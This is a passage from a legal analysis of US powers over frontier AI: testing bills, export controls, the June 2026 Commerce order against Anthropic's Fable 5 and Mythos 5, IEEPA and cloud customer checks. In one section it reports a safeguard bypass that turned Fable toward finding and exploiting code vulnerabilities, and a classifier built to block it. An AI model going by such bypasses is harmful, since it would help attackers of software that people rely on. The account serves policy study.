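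Ball and Frazier explain why developers might cooperate without being threatened. If a developer skipped testing and criminals then used its model to attack hospitals or election offices, it would face public anger, and Congress might respond with much stricter rules. A review of two or three weeks is a small burden by comparison. The government could also use the test results without controlling the release. CAISI could warn CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, which could use its Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to pay for help finding and fixing weaknesses. To use the fund, officials would have to determine that a specific, significant cyber incident was likely to occur imminently. Ball and Frazier think the mass release of a strong hacking model would probably qualify, but a release is not itself an attack, so officials might need evidence that someone planned to use the model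 for an attack.

Their argument dates from May, before the restriction on Anthropic. The GPT-5.6 episode fits Conner's account better, since OpenAI had planned a different launch and waited for the government's approval. Astra is more ambiguous, because a company can submit a model both to avoid trouble and to get testing it finds useful. The clearest evidence would come from a developer that openly declined a review and released its model anyway, and the system would look voluntary if officials did nothing.

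This arrangement still differs legally from a license. A manufacturer that sells an unapproved pacemaker breaks the law, but a developer that ignores a request to wait does not, unless officials follow up with a binding order under another statute. The developer might also have a claim against the government. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use threats against private companies to suppress speech they dislike. A developer would have to show that releasing its model counts as speech and that officials threatened it rather than just trying to persuade it. That would be hard to prove while the government's standards stay secret.

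### Bills in Congress

Congress had not enacted a testing requirement by the start of December 2026. The most direct proposal is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on November 10. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them and before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also have to give the agency information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check whether the models could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and would also look for cyber threats.

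The NSA would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension. In most cases the developer could release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, so the bill would create a power to block releases. But the developer could release the model if the government missed the deadline, whereas a medical device stays off the market until the FDA approves it.

Other proposals would rely more on private evaluators or civilian agencies. Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, introduced in June, would require independent audits and regular safety assessments, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senator Mark Warner has proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead a process to test and verify models. Senator Maria Cantwell also wants a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen.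 Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which cites a Politico report. Developers would have to test their models and submit to periodic evaluation by outside firms registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay these firms as long as payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of certain catastrophes would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours. Commerce would need a judge's order to stop the model.

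Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They would need Republican votes to override a veto, and El Cronista reported in October that President Trump had ruled out federal regulation of AI.

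## Export controls on models and on access to them

The voluntary testing system gets much of its force from an order that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic in June 2026. Commerce issued it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. ECRA has no expiry date, and officials can use it without declaring an emergency. The law's text on GovInfo requires the President to regulate exports of controlled items and certain activities of Americans "wherever located."

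### How the regulations work

BIS carries out ECRA through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). These cover items of American origin anywhere in the world, items that leave the United States, and some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. A company needs a license only if another rule requires one for the item, destination, recipient or use.

Many of these rules are tied to the Commerce Control List, which gives each item a code and the reasons for controlling it. In January 2025, the Biden administration added the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the list under code 4E091 and required a license to export them anywhere, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November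 2026, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

Other rules depend on who will receive an item or how they will use it, and they can apply even if the item is not on the list. For example, an exporter may need a license if it knows that a product will help build a missile or that the buyer is on the Entity List of restricted companies. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce added seven firms to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, including Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company.

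When BIS knows of a risk that the exporter doesn't, it can impose a license requirement through an "is informed" letter, as it did with Nvidia in 2022. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. It keeps the letters private and often follows them with a public rule.

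An export can also take place inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, the regulations treat the release as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. An American laboratory that showed controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa would be exporting it to India. The rule would not apply to an engineer with a green card, because US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

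ECRA's power over the activities of Americans covers only work connected with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. An American who maintained computers for a foreign military intelligence agency might need a license even if he supplied no American product. The power does not cover merely using a chatbot at home.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exclude most published software and technology, meaning material that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. Model weights posted for free download therefore generally fall outside the EAR.

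### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on June 9, 2026. They are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive cybersecurity work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. An administration official told Axios that the government first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. When that failed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter, which reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12.

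Lutnick required a license before Anthropic could export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date. The order also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff.

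Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the shutdown necessary to ensure compliance. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), posted on June 30, explained that Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time.

Over the weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15, and negotiations continued for two weeks.

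On June 23, Legion, an American company that makes software for litigators and is a customer of Anthropic, sued the US government over the order. Its main argument was that Commerce had exceeded its powers under ECRA. Legion said it had lost the tool at the center of its product development and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential," according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It had a more direct complaint about its Canadian developers, who work from Canada and were covered by the order, than about its American staff, who lost access because of how Anthropic complied.

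Three days later, Lutnick partly relaxed the order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter in which he dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time."

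Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion then dropped its claims. No judge ruled on whether the order was lawful.

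### What the two sides said had happened

Lutnick's stated reason was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not say what evidence he had. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a fuller account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass Fable's safeguards, and that the bypass made the model work as a cyber weapon. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

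Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In its June 30 post, Anthropic wrote that Fable had found several vulnerabilities this way and shown how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploitation task to eight other models, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and models from two competitors, and all eight could do it.

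Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also rejected harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic said CAISI considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

These are an interested company's claims about its own product, but they are specific, and the government has published nothing comparable. Officials may have had other concerns. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with it.

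Even if Anthropic's test results are right, they may not settle the argument. Hoefer points out that a government can restrict a model because it adds to what adversaries could already do, or simply because it has a dangerous capability. Anthropic's comparison with eight other models addresses only the first reason. An official relying on the second could reply that the capability was dangerous in any model, but would then have to explain why the other eight stayed on the market.

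### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), the part of ECRA on emerging technologies. It requires the Secretary to set controls on technology the government has identified as essential to national security and allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export."

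Congress therefore approved of letters as a way to control a new technology, but it also described how the government must first identify that technology. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, the President must run a continuing process with the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, among other agencies, that includes a period for public notice and comment.

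In a June 18 letter, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed these steps (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). BIS Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler partly answered them in July, when he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been no interagency review of the order and that the law did not require one. He explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications but do not have to approve "is informed" letters (S&P Global, 2026).

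Kessler's answer fits the second provision better than the first. Section 4817 doesn't require other agencies to approve each letter, but it authorizes controls only on technology that has already been through the identification process. The government could cite a 2018 notice in which BIS named AI as a field that might contain emerging technologies. That notice asked for comments on broad categories, so it would be weak evidence that the government had identified Fable, Mythos, or frontier models in general.

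The second provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. It has no identification process, but it does not obviously support a worldwide ban. The best argument for one is that the provision also covers diversion, in which a buyer in a harmless country passes the item on, and anyone with access to Fable could in principle have used it on behalf of Chinese intelligence.

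By that reasoning, however, BIS could use a rule about a few countries to restrict sales to every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis to worry about foreign intelligence services, but says a worldwide license requirement on these grounds has no precedent. Commerce could also have used the weights control, which was still formally part of the regulations in June though the department had stopped enforcing it, but Lutnick did not rely on it.

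Both provisions also assume that the company is exporting something. Whether Anthropic was doing so depends on whether the supposed export is the weights, the model's answers, or use of the model over the internet.

### Weights

Model weights are the easiest of the three to fit into export law, because they are a file that a company can send abroad. A developer that copied unpublished weights to a server in Singapore would be exporting them in the ordinary sense. ECRA defines exports to include sending an item out of the country "in any manner," so an electronic transfer counts.

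The law is less certain when a foreign employee handles weights inside the United States. The deemed export rule covers technology and source code but not the object code that computers execute. If a court accepted Mark and Scher's comparison of weights to object code, a developer could give such employees access to the weights without a license.

The Biden administration classified model weights as technology rather than software, under the code 4E091, where the E marks technology (software has a D). The Harvard Law Review essay and Rozenshtein also treat weights as technology. That is probably the better reading, since weights record what a developer learned at great expense about how to make a model work. But BIS has removed its only written rule on the point. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the November rule deleted the weights control and a related one on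 weights that foreign developers train using American technology.

A control on weights would have done little to restrict Fable's customers, because the weights stayed on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners operated and customers received only the answers.

### Outputs

The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could meet this definition. If a foreign customer asked Fable for help building a controlled hacking tool and received working instructions, Anthropic would have sent the customer controlled information, even though a machine wrote the instructions.

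This theory avoids any dispute over whether the customer received something, but it covers only answers that contain controlled technology, which would not include a recipe or a summary of a novel. Instructions already available to the public would normally fall under the exclusion for published information. Anthropic's claim that Fable had found "previously known" vulnerabilities could therefore help the company in court, at least if someone had published them.

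Lutnick restricted the models themselves rather than basing his order on particular answers, and according to Mayer Brown he did not identify the controlled items that the models helped to develop or use. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to argue that Anthropic could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. That argument depends on how well the safeguards worked, which was the two sides' main disagreement. If a court found that the filters stopped nearly all dangerous answers, the theory would support an order to improve the filters or block certain requests, but hardly a total ban.

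### Remote access

The government's broadest claim was that letting a foreign person use a model is itself an export. For users inside the United States, that claim depends on how the EAR defines "release." A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes technology or source code to them in speech or writing.

A Fable customer types a request and reads a reply, but never sees the model's weights, source code or design. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that a theoretical chance to obtain technology is not a release. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that it would be "a considerable stretch" to call an exchange with a chatbot a release of the model.

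For users abroad, the government could rely on the statute's wider language about sending an item out of the country, but that language requires the item to leave, and the model stays where it is. BIS considered the similar case of customers using software over the internet in three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014. It took the position that such use is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026 and that companies had widely relied on them. A court would be unlikely to defer to the bureau if it suddenly changed its reading of its own rules.

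Commerce's best reply would be that remote access transfers the technology a little at a time, through distillation. A developer can send another company's model a huge number of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers. If a Chinese laboratory copied enough of Fable's abilities this way, it would gain much of what it could have gained by stealing the weights. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of extracting its models' capabilities through systematic questioning.

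BIS's treatment of object code counts against this argument. A skilled programmer can reconstruct something like the original source code from object code, slowly and with difficulty, but BIS does not count giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the chance of laborious copying should make access to a model an export when it does not make sharing object code one.

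Distillation also takes far more queries than an ordinary customer sends. It would be reasonable to cite the risk of distillation when restricting accounts that send millions of systematic queries, or customers with ties to a rival laboratory, but that risk is a poor reason to cut off a Canadian programmer who uses Fable to check his code.

### Bills and rules on remote access

On January 12, 2026, five months before the letter, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would settle much of this. The bill would add remote access to the activities that BIS can regulate under ECRA, so BIS could require licenses for it and punish violations. The sponsors were mainly concerned about Chinese companies that rent time on restricted chips in foreign data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but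 the bill covers controlled items in general.

Mayer Brown infers from the bill that BIS does not yet have this power, since Congress would otherwise have no need to grant it. The inference is reasonable but not decisive, because courts are wary of drawing conclusions from a bill that only one chamber has passed, and legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power that an agency may already hold. The vote is more persuasive alongside the three advisory opinions, because it shows that the House and the bureau understood the law the same way.

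The bill was still before the Senate in late July, when The Blaze's opinion piece *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026) argued that it went too far and that transfers of weights should face stronger controls than ordinary use of a monitored service. In November, members of Congress were also trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would bar China from remote access to the most advanced chips, according to Lau and colleagues.

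BIS has restricted remote computing without treating it as an export. Its rule of November 19 requires a license to send advanced chips to any data center that will provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

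An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts for about 16,000 units. A data center would reach the threshold by renting out the equivalent of 750 H100s. Chips already abroad can also need a new license if their data center later takes on Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS can extend the requirement to particular companies by letter.

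The legal basis for this rule is much firmer, because the chips are physical goods that cross a border. The rule can keep a Chinese developer from training a model on rented American chips in Malaysia. It does not restrict a foreign customer who uses an American company's model on servers in the United States, so it gives Commerce no new support for the department's action in June.

### How far the power extends

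Commerce can use these rules now to stop a developer from sending unpublished weights to a foreign military or another restricted user. Its authority to control weights worldwide is arguable, since BIS would have to write a new rule or defend another letter like Lutnick's. Its authority to ban foreign access to a running model is also arguable, but the case for it is weak.

| What Commerce wants to restrict | Foreign person abroad | Foreign person in the United States | American user |
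|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished weights | Usable now for restricted users; otherwise arguable | Arguable | None |
| Answers that contain controlled technology | Arguable | Arguable | None |
| All use of a model over the internet | Arguable, but weak | Arguable, but weaker still | None |
| Published weights | None | None | None |

The power proved stronger in practice than these grades suggest. Commerce took a model with hundreds of millions of users off the market within hours. By the time the controls ended, Anthropic had also agreed to things Commerce had no clear power to demand: to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant bypasses quickly, and to provide computing power for government research. Kessler told the House committee that developers now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate with the President's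 voluntary framework.

Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. A developer that verified its customers' citizenship or residency could obey a similar order and keep serving Americans. Such checks would also make an order politically easier to issue, because the government could cut off foreigners without angering voters and businesses at home. Developers that build these checks may therefore make future restrictions on foreign users more likely.

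Export law does not let Commerce bar an American company from offering a model to Americans. Officials worried that domestic criminals would misuse a model would need a different statute. The sanctions power under IEEPA covers more kinds of transactions, but it also requires a foreign element.

Export controls also exclude published weights. Commerce could try to send a letter before a developer posted them, but it would have to explain why the exclusion does not protect the act of publishing, and it would face the free speech objections that encryption researchers raised in the 1990s. A letter sent after publication could not recall the copies.

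Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly way to control the models that remain private. BIS could place them in 0Y521, the control list's holding category for items the bureau has not yet classified. It would have to publish the technical features that bring a model under control, so developers could check their own models before release. This would answer the complaint that Commerce singled out one company by private letter, but BIS would still need to show that remote use of a model is an export.

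## Emergency economic powers under IEEPA

Commerce's hardest task in June 2026 was to show that a foreigner who uses a model over the internet receives an export. Using the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) would have avoided that problem, because it applies to almost any transaction or property with a foreign element, whether or not something leaves the country. Congress passed it in 1977, and presidents have used it mostly for sanctions, such as freezing a foreign official's bank accounts. Bullock and colleagues report that 65 of the 71 emergencies presidents had declared under the National Emergencies Act since 1976 relied solely or mainly on IEEPA.

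### From a threat to an order

The President can use IEEPA only after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. A foreign party must also have an interest in the transaction, and the action must fall under one of the verbs in the statute.

The threat must be "unusual and extraordinary" and have its source "in whole or substantial part" outside the United States. Foreign hackers who misuse an American model could meet that test. The test would be harder to apply to a model that escapes its developer's control, since the danger would start in an American data center.

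The President must then declare a national emergency about that threat, which is easy to do. In the 2026 tariff case, the government argued that courts cannot review a declaration at all. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Dozens of these emergencies remain in force, including the first, declared over the Iranian hostage crisis. The President must consult Congress where possible and report to it every six months.

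Section 1701(b), reproduced in *International Emergency Economic Powers*, lets the President use IEEPA only against a threat for which he has declared an emergency. For example, he could not use an emergency about foreign hacking to restrict a model because it might help someone make a pathogen.

The third requirement is a foreign interest. In the official text, govinfo's *Presidential authorities*, the main clause covers dealings in "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest." The clause also requires a person or property subject to American jurisdiction, and an American developer meets that requirement.

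IEEPA lets the President investigate, block, regulate, direct, compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. He can act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise," so he can forbid a type of transaction and then license the ones that meet his conditions. He can also require anyone to keep records of these transactions and report on them under oath. He can confiscate foreign property only during armed hostilities or after an attack.

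A company that breaks an order faces a civil penalty of $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violations are crimes. Complying with an order discharges a company's obligations to the other party, so a developer that cut off foreign subscribers under an IEEPA order would have a defense if they sued for breach of contract.

### The tariff ruling and the nine verbs

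In 2025, President Trump became the first President to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. He declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits and relied on the Act's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorize tariffs.

All six justices in the majority agreed on how to read IEEPA's nine verbs, though only three relied on the major questions doctrine. None of the verbs refers to tariffs or duties, and the government could not name another statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. Roberts added that if "regulate" were as broad as the dissent claimed, the other eight verbs would be "wasted ink." He read each verb as a distinct way of sanctioning foreigners or controlling Americans engaged in foreign commerce.

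The government had also argued that a President who may prohibit imports must be able to take the milder step of taxing them. The majority replied that tariffs differ from the listed powers "in kind, not degree." This matters for AI because compulsory testing could be supported by a similar argument, that a President who may ban foreign sales of a model may also allow them on condition that the developer has it tested first.

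That argument survives the ruling better than the tariff argument did, because a test raises no revenue and the statute mentions licenses. A fee on every foreign subscription would be much more vulnerable. So would a condition on conduct with no foreign element, such as allowing a developer to sell abroad only if it also delays its release to Americans. A judge could see that condition as a way to control domestic business, which the statute's verbs do not cover.

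The majority also treated the lack of earlier IEEPA tariffs as strong evidence that the power did not exist. A developer could make the same argument against an order to stop a domestic training run. The government would get little help from *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court let the President suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran although IEEPA's text did not authorize it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) notes that the majority called that decision "exceedingly narrow."

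The ruling does not disturb ordinary sanctions. Roberts declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports, and he cited past orders that blocked diamonds from Sierra Leone and banned dealings with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. A ban on selling computing time to a hostile military's laboratory would be much closer to those orders than to a tariff.

### Three transactions

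Suppose a Malaysian company rents 5,000 GPUs in Virginia to train a model. The foreign element is clear because the company has an interest in the rental contract, the money it pays and the data it stores there. The President could ban the rental, require a license for it or make the cloud provider report it. Treasury already restricts certain cloud-based services under its Russia sanctions, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. The government can use this power now if the customer poses the kind of threat described in an existing emergency declaration.

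Suppose an American developer sells subscriptions to customers in Germany. Each customer has an interest in the subscription, so the government would not have to prove that the developer exported anything. It could also reach a sale to a German living in California without relying on the theory of deemed exports, because he is still a foreign national.

Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government could use IEEPA to require a safety evaluation before an American developer sells subscriptions abroad. Developers usually offer the same model at home, so officials would usually be testing the model Americans use. But a developer could avoid the test by giving up its foreign customers. Whether IEEPA grants this power is open to dispute, mainly because its exemption for information might cover what the customers are buying.

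In the third case, an American company with American shareholders and lenders has trained a model in its own data center and has not sold it to anyone. No foreigner has an interest in the chips, the electricity or the weights. The President could declare an emergency about foreign misuse of such models, but IEEPA would give him no authority here because there is no foreign property or transaction to regulate. Ball and Frazier likewise expect courts to reject IEEPA as a basis for making American companies submit models for review.

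### Foreign investors, staff and chips

In practice, frontier AI developers usually have foreign investors, employees and customers, and IEEPA requires only that a foreign country or national have "any interest" in the property. Treasury's sanctions regulations define an interest as one "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect."

IEEPA covers property in which a foreign country or national has an "interest," and courts have sometimes read that word broadly. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), the Seventh Circuit let the government freeze the assets of an Illinois charity. Although the charity was an American corporation with legal title to the money, the court gave more weight to the fact that it held the money for the benefit of people abroad.

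A government lawyer could argue that a foreign fund with 3 percent of a developer's shares benefits from the developer's chips as a charity's beneficiaries benefit from its money. The comparison is weak because a charity's money exists to help its beneficiaries, while a shareholder owns part of the company and has no claim to any particular chip. This reading would also bring most of the economy under the President's emergency powers, since almost every large listed American company has some foreign shareholders. The majority in *Learning Resources* was unwilling to find a much narrower power in the same clause.

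The argument would be stronger if foreigners owned most of the developer or the data center it used. A rough benchmark is Treasury's practice of treating a company as blocked when sanctioned persons together own at least half of it.

Foreign staff and customers add less to the President's power over AI training under IEEPA. An engineer from India has an interest in her salary and employment contract, but the developer normally owns the model she works on. A customer in France has an interest in the service he has paid for, but not in the next model's training run. The President could arguably forbid the developer to deal with either of them, or block a foreign investor's shares. Such orders might leave the developer short of people or money, but it could keep running its computers.

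The government could also justify using IEEPA by pointing to the foreign origin of AI equipment, since factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips used for AI. President Trump applied this argument to the power grid on August 26, 2026, in the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). The order cites IEEPA and lets the Energy Department prohibit purchases of certain foreign-produced electrical equipment. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Declares National Emergency To Secure U.S. Bulk-Power System*, the department can also order companies to isolate, replace or remove equipment they have already installed.

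The order could delay a data center that needs a new high-voltage connection, but only if the Energy Department links the equipment to a covered foreign entity and finds a risk such as sabotage or remote intrusion. A similar order on chips could force a developer to unplug part of its cluster, but it would need evidence that the hardware itself was dangerous. It would not fit an ordinary chip that was training a dangerous American model, and the developer could also argue that the foreign manufacturer's interest in the chip ended when it was paid.

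### The exemption for information

The President may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit certain exchanges "directly or indirectly," even when they have an obvious foreign element. One exemption protects personal communications that do not transfer "anything of value." Another, the Berman Amendment, protects imports and exports of "information or informational materials." Congress wanted to keep trade sanctions from restricting the flow of ideas. Great Lakes Customs Law's *Trump Tariff Exemption* calls the amendment a hard limit on presidential authority.

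The 1988 version of the exemption listed materials such as publications, films and photographs. In 1994 Congress added information itself, "regardless of format or medium of transmission," along with compact disks, CD-ROMs, artworks and news wire feeds. The exemption applies to commercial sales as well as gifts.

Courts applied the Berman Amendment to software platforms in 2020, after President Trump used IEEPA against the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat. In September, a federal judge in Washington blocked a ban on new TikTok downloads. He found that the government was probably restricting both informational materials and personal communications, even though its rules formally covered business dealings with the app. A judge in Pennsylvania blocked further TikTok restrictions in October under the same amendment. A judge in California also blocked the WeChat ban in a preliminary ruling,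 but relied on the First Amendment. President Biden revoked the orders in 2021, before any appeals court settled the question.

Whether IEEPA's exemption for informational materials covers AI may depend on what the developer sends abroad. A model's outputs have the best claim, since most of them are text, images or code that a person can read. Treasury's sanctions rules generally exclude material that did not fully exist at the time of the transaction, and a model produces an output only after a customer asks for it. But the statute has no such condition, and it protects news wire feeds, whose subscribers pay for stories that nobody has written yet.

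Weights already exist when a developer sends them, and a file of numbers is information in some format. A developer could also point out that the exemption lists CD-ROMs, which carry programs as well as documents. The government would reply that the listed items are things people read, watch or listen to, while weights control what a machine does. Roberts reasoned similarly in the tariff case, where he interpreted "regulate" by its neighboring words. Treasury's rules for Iran exclude exports of software covered by the EAR from the exemption, which suggests how the department would treat weights, though courts no longer have to defer to that view. The government probably has the better argument, but Bullock and colleagues consider the question unsettled.

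The statute's exemption also does not cover some exports, including those the government controls for national security under sections 4604 and 4605 of Title 50. Congress repealed both sections in 2018, when it passed the current export law. Government lawyers could argue that controls under the current law replace those under the repealed sections, but BIS no longer has a control on weights, so the government would first need to issue a new one.

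Subscriptions are the hardest to classify. The government could argue that a subscription is a service, more like consulting than a book. It could add that TikTok carried videos and messages that people had made, while a model can do a customer's work, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software. The developer would answer that banning subscriptions indirectly bans the model's answers, and similar reasoning defeated the TikTok rules. Legion argued in its lawsuit over the Anthropic order that Fable was informational material, but no judge ruled on that.

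A complete ban on foreign access to a chatbot would probably be vulnerable under IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, because most of what customers receive is ordinary writing. An order that blocked only help with hacking would be easier to defend. The Harvard Law Review essay calls IEEPA a "shakier" basis than the EAR for the June order, partly because of this exemption.

The exemption limits the power to "regulate or prohibit" but does not mention the power to investigate or require reports. So the government could argue that it may make a developer disclose its foreign customers, even if it may not stop the developer from serving them. The developer would argue that compulsory reporting is indirect regulation. The government's reading is arguable, and information could still move freely under it.

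### Customer checks by cloud providers

The exemption matters much less for rented computing power, which the government has tried hardest to regulate under IEEPA. The effort began on April 1, 2015, when President Obama declared an emergency over "malicious cyber-enabled activities" directed from abroad. Foreign hackers could hide behind servers they rented from American companies. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to write rules for these rentals. President Biden's October 2023 order called for the rules to also require reports about AI training.

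BIS proposed a rule under both orders on January 29, 2024. It covered "infrastructure as a service," meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers can run software they choose. The law firm Blank Rome divides the proposal into three parts. Providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify foreign customers' identities. Commerce could restrict access by certain foreign persons or by customers in certain countries. Providers would also have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

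To comply, a provider would first need a written program for identifying customers, similar to banks' customer checks. To tell which customers are foreign, it would almost certainly have to question Americans too. The Secretary of Commerce could exempt providers from the requirements (Arnold & Porter, 2024). Providers would have a year after the rule became final to set up their programs, according to Mondaq.

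A provider would have to report any transaction that it knew "results or could result in" the training of a covered model. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that deliberately avoiding this knowledge would count as having it. BIS left the technical threshold for the Secretary of Commerce to publish later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model.

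The definition refers to cyberattacks because they are the subject of the 2015 emergency. The President would probably have to declare another emergency to collect reports on models that might help with biological weapons but not with hacking. The legal basis is otherwise solid because the customers are foreign, the statute expressly allows compulsory reports, and renting out a chip is not publishing. Bullock and colleagues found this use of IEEPA much less controversial than President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act.

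The rule still appears to be a proposal. The comment period closed in April 2024, and in 2026 VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a blog post by a company that sells identity checks, described the final version as still to come. When President Trump rescinded the Biden order in January 2025, he removed the instruction behind the AI training reports but left his own 2021 order in place. BIS could use that order to finish the customer checks, but it would probably need a new instruction for the training reports, because IEEPA gives its powers to the President and Commerce has only what he delegates. Both parts are arguable until BIS issues a final rule.

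BIS has also added similar checks to its export licenses for advanced chips. Under conditions Mayer Brown (2026) described in January, applicants must submit the procedures their customers use to prevent unauthorized remote access. They must also identify end users in countries such as China and Russia. If the customer offers AI as a service, the applicant must verify that the customer has committed to disclose any transfer of model weights.

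These conditions come from export law and apply to companies that want to ship chips abroad. A provider that rents chips in Virginia to a foreign developer does not need such a license. Arnold & Porter points out that the provider is already expected to know its customers under sanctions and export rules. But without the 2024 rule, it has no general duty to tell the government that a customer is training a frontier model.

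## Foreign investment review and limits on investment abroad

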